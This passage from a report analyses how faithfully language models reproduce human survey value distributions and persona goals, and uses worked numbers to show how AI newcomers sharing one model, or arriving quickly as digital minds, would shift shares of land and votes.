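The last figure for Llama 8B means little, because 85 per cent of its answers there were unusable. But the smallest model came closest to the human spread when giving single answers, so greater capability doesn't seem to solve the problem.

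Chen and colleagues describe the US results for probabilities as essentially the human distribution. That may be good enough for market research, but a population draw needs more precision. If people split 70 to 30 on a question, a model that split 83 to 17 would have a divergence of 0.017. A model that split about 95 to 5 would have a divergence of 0.082, which is Sonnet's score for single answers. These splits are only illustrations, because the published figures are averages over questions with different numbers of answers and the errors can go in either direction.

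The models also exaggerated how much a person's identity determines their opinions. Among real Americans, political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks, but in the models' answers they explained up to about 67 per cent. An AI asked to take on the goals of "a conservative farmer" might therefore adopt a caricature of those goals. The models were poor at guessing individual answers, too. On the World Values Survey, Sonnet's single answers were right 24 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for always guessing the most common answer in a person's demographic group.

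Some of this difficulty appears to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models, which had not had this training, with assistants made from them. It used 59 economics questions that Pew had asked in 2019. The models gave open-ended answers, as if in an interview, and another model sorted their replies into the survey's categories.

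The base models' answers had an average total variation distance of 0.25 to 0.27 from the human shares, compared with 0.37 to 0.46 for the assistants. Assuming that every answer was equally popular would have given 0.27, so even the base models were hardly better than that on this measure, though they were clearly better on Wasserstein distance. The base models shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70 per cent of their real size, while the assistants roughly doubled them.

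When asked to estimate the shares instead, the assistants mostly did better than the base models. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on this task, did best, with a distance of 0.14. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that an assistant asked to play a Republican is still an assistant playing a part, which leaves less room for variety. They also mention a simpler explanation, that the extra training just makes answers less random. They could not check whether the most capable models show the same pattern, because companies don't release the base versions.

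Assistant training can't fully explain the lack of variety. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that ordinary statistical predictors also produced too little variety. If we know only a few facts about each person, our best guess will usually be close to the average, so guesses for a thousand people will vary less than their actual answers. When the researchers removed safety training from two models, the spread of answers grew in one and shrank in the other.

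How closely the spread of a model's answers matches that of people's also depends heavily on how the model is prompted. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared two ways of prompting models on an American election survey. With one, the standard deviation of the answers was on average 0.04 higher than among people, and with the other it was 0.42 lower.

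### Choosing goals and giving them to the newcomer

A creator can make the draw without a language model. The ten landowners could write down their goals, and the creator could roll a ten-sided die to choose among them. For a population too large to ask, the creator could use a survey, or perhaps a model's estimate of one, and draw from the results with a random number generator. Giving the newcomer the chosen goals is harder.

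The easiest method is to write the goals into the model's instructions. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested something like this in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey. Asking GPT-5.4 to answer as a person from a given country reduced the average distance between its answers and that country's from 0.344 to 0.313. Asking it to predict how such a person would answer reduced the distance to 0.270. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, both methods reduced the distance by only about 0.02.

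These figures make the models look worse than they are. Wedgwood and colleagues compared one answer from the model with the whole spread of human answers, and no single answer can match people who disagree. On a yes-or-no question that splits people 70 to 30, the best answer is still 0.3 away. Even so, a method that hardly changes Claude's survey answers doesn't look like a reliable way to give it a landowner's goals.

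Small failures of faithfulness matter more as the number of newcomers grows. If one in three newcomers meant to be a B turns out to be an A, type A's expected share is 70.9 per cent instead of 70 after one newcomer, and 79.9 per cent after 990. Drawing more newcomers reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct a consistent bias.

Errors that are equally likely for both types also favour the minority. If one newcomer in ten turns out to be the opposite of the type drawn, type A's expected share after 990 newcomers falls to 66 per cent, because A is drawn more often and so more newcomers switch from A to B than from B to A.

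### What survey answers don't reveal about goals

Even a perfect match on a survey would leave us unsure what an AI would do with an eleventh of the land. A model that correctly estimates that 30 per cent of people want farms has some accurate information about people, but its own goal for the land could be farms, wilderness, or nothing at all.

Models' answers also depend on the situation described in the question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions across 625 scenarios and compared the results with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They scored the models and people on ten scales from a standard theory of human values, including power, tradition and benevolence. The models' scores on most scales shifted when the situation involved strong social norms or a strict hierarchy. Scores for power and pleasure-seeking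 shifted easily, while those for benevolence hardly changed.

The study concludes that models have a stable core of values beneath this variation, and that the core is narrower than any human population. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the least varied national group. But the two newest models in its table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, varied more than twice as much as any other model listed, so language models' values may not stay this narrow.

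It is also unclear what the variation measures, because the human data show differences between people, while the model data show differences between one model's answers to different prompts. A survey might record the same split from two neighbours who disagree about whether to farm land or leave it wild as from one landowner who keeps changing his mind. A creator who wants seven As and three Bs needs ten agents with steady goals, and a model that changes its answer with the wording of the prompt might provide none.

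Surveys provide even less evidence about self-regarding preferences. Wedgwood and colleagues left out questions about respondents' satisfaction with their own lives, health and neighbourhoods because these don't apply to a language model. That was sensible for their purposes, but existing agents would need the answers to such questions to know whether a new AI wanted a large garden for itself or was happy for somebody else to have one.

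A value type is a combination of views, and a model could also get the combinations wrong. Suppose half of a population wants wild land and low taxes, and the other half wants farms and high taxes. A model could match the population on each question separately but produce all four combinations equally often, so half of the newcomers would hold a pair of views that no incumbent holds. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore proposes a way to judge models by more than their match on individual questions.

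### Are children any more predictable?

Children don't reliably share their parents' goals either, so it may be unfair to ask more of AIs. Matthew Barnett, whose forum post on unaligned AIs came up earlier, made this argument in a discussion with Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher. Barnett expected AIs trained on human writing to pick up many human ideas about what is valuable, even if nobody managed to align them. Shah thought it safer to rely on humans, whose values we know something about.

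Shah illustrated his view with a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, humanity holds a thousand of them, and yours is one of the thousand. An AI that gives equal weight to everything humans value gives yours a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds some number S of the million, chosen at random. The chance that yours is among them is S/1,000,000, and if it is, it gets a weight of 1/S, so its expected weight is one in a million, whatever S is. The unaligned AI is what this report calls a source draw. In this model, a source draw cuts the expected weight of somebody's already represented values by a factor of a thousand, and raises that of a set of values nobody now holds from zero to one in a million.

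Barnett replied that the next generation of humans is a new draw too. We know that some people alive today are utilitarians, but not how many people will be in a century. The answer that future people will still be human seems to assume that moral values are mostly innate. One could also point to our long experience of human generations, but Barnett noted that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural movement 500 or 1,000 years ago.

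Shah accepted that human values might drift and said this worried him a little. He still expected future people's values to be closer to his own than an unaligned AI's would be, because he shares much more background with them. Values needn't be innate for this to be true, since some might be useful in almost any human culture but of no use to AIs. He later gave the example of utilitarianism, which he thought owed a lot to humans feeling pleasure, pain and empathy. Barnett thought AIs might well feel pleasure and pain too.

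Goals can drift with both human and AI newcomers, but the size of the drift matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human newcomer has an 80 per cent chance of taking its goals from a random incumbent and otherwise wants something neither existing type values, while for an AI newcomer the chance is 50 per cent. After one newcomer, type A's expected share is 68.7 per cent in the human case and 66.8 per cent in the AI case. After 90 newcomers, it is 57 per cent and 38.5 per cent. Shah can therefore worry a little about children and a lot about machines that could multiply faster.

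The survey evidence partly supports each side. Zhang and colleagues found that most models were further from their closest country than the two most different countries were from each other, which supports Shah. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's distance from the global human average was only about 15 per cent greater than the average distance between humans, which makes it less alien than the stereotype of a paperclip-maximiser suggests. Neither result directly tests Barnett's comparison, which would require measuring how far apart successive human generations are.

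### A thousand agents running on one model

So far, we have assumed that each newcomer has its own goals. But training a large model is expensive and running another copy is cheap, so a creator who wants 990 newcomers will probably train one model and run it 990 times. If the creator draws goals only once, before training, all 990 newcomers will have the same goals.

With the original seven As and three Bs, type A's expected share is still 70 per cent. If each newcomer's goals come from a separate draw from the original ten, the earlier formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.014 for that share. If all 990 share one draw, the standard deviation is about 0.45, because type A ends up with almost all of the land or almost none.

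The choice between separate draws and a single draw matters a lot to anyone who dislikes risk. A B incumbent with square-root utility would value separate draws almost as highly as a guaranteed 30 per cent share for its type, but would accept a guaranteed 11 per cent instead of the single draw. A B who cares only about control might prefer the single draw, because it raises the Bs' chance of ending up with more than half of the land from almost zero to 30 per cent.

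Training more models reduces the risk, but slowly. The table assumes that each model runs an equal number of the 990 newcomers and that each model's goals come from a separate draw among the original ten.

| Separately drawn models | Standard deviation of type A's share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 |
| 3 | 26 |
| 10 | 14 |
| 99 | 4.6 |
| 990 | 1.4 |

In practice, some models will be more popular than others. If five models run 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the newcomers, the standard deviation is 26 points, about the same as with three equally popular models.

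Models from different companies may not be independent draws either, because companies train on much of the same text and often want similar assistants. Zhang and colleagues sorted the people in their survey into five groups. The rarest group, about a tenth of respondents, combines a taste for novelty with a desire for power and independence. Nine of the 12 models they list as closed-source were closest to this group, whereas twelve independent draws from humanity would put only one or two there. This is weaker evidence of similarity across companies than it looks, because six of the nine models come from OpenAI and a model outside the normal human range will tend to be nearest to an extreme group. Still, models from four different companies were closest to the same group.

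When there are many newcomers, even slight dependence greatly increases the standard deviation. Suppose every newcomer has its own model, but each model has a one-in-ten chance of taking its goals from a single shared draw instead of a separate one. The standard deviation rises from 1.4 points to 4.8. If the chance is one in three, it rises to 15, about the same as with only ten models.

A creator could try to restore independence by giving each copy different instructions, based on 990 separate draws. That brings back the problem of faithfulness, since instructions may change a model's answers only slightly or turn an incumbent's goals into a caricature. The copies would also still depend on the same model. If the company replaced it with a new version, all 990 might change at once. Zhang and colleagues found different values in successive versions of the same model.

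Alternatively, the copies could share a single claim, as they would under vote-splitting. The 990 newcomers would then hold an eleventh of the land between them, and type A would end up with either 7/11 or 8/11, as it would with one newcomer. This seems fair if the copies are one agent in many places, but less fair if each has its own memories and projects, since each would get only a 990th of what a landowner gets.

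We don't know how many agents run on the most popular models today. The closest figure in Caviola and Saad (2025), *Futures with Digital Minds*, is OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in February 2025. This doesn't tell us the number of agents per model, because one person can start dozens of conversations and ChatGPT has offered more than one model. None of these conversations has a recognised claim to land, a vote or an income, so they don't dilute anyone's share in the sense used here. But a single company can already serve a very large number of people at once, and if its systems ever gained such claims, the number of newcomers could be enormous from the first day.

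### How quickly newcomers might arrive

Caviola and Saad asked experts how such a population might grow. In February and March 2025, they surveyed 67 people about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. The other four claimed no specific expertise. All 67 gave numerical estimates and could explain them in writing.

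The median respondent put the chance that anyone will ever create a digital mind at 73 per cent, and the chance of this happening by 2040 at 40 per cent. For the question about growth, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They estimated how long all digital minds together would take to match the "welfare capacity" (how much they could benefit or suffer in ways that matter morally) of various numbers of humans.

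| Equivalent number of humans | Median years after the first digital mind | Mean years, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 13 |
| 1 million | 2 | 33 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 89 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 498 |

The medians imply that the total would grow about tenfold a year between the first year and the tenth. The means are much higher because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries or longer.

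Respondents who expected fast growth pointed out that the computers used to train the first digital mind could immediately run many copies of it. Some thought its creator would soon be running thousands or millions of copies. Others expected shortages of energy or money, government limits, or a public backlash to slow growth. One noted that assuming a digital mind is created by 2040 makes fast growth more likely, because creating more would then probably not be very hard.

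Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Their survey also measured welfare capacity, not the number of agents with a claim to a share. One digital mind might have the welfare capacity of a thousand people and still be owed only one vote. Caviola and Saad considered telling respondents how to count digital minds but could not find a suitable rule. Allocating land and votes would require such a rule, since the same data centre could be counted as one newcomer or a million.

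Respondents also expected public support for giving digital minds full civil rights to remain limited in the first ten years, so even a large population of them might have no recognised share. If each digital mind did have the same claim as a human, and their number matched the median estimates, the effect on humans would depend on the date. With about eight billion humans, a billion digital minds after five years would reduce each human's share by a ninth, and a trillion after ten years would leave humans with a combined share of 0.8 per cent.

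If 70 per cent of people were type A and the billion newcomers all ran on one model, a single draw would leave type A with either 73 or 62 per cent. With a trillion newcomers, it would give nearly everything to one type.
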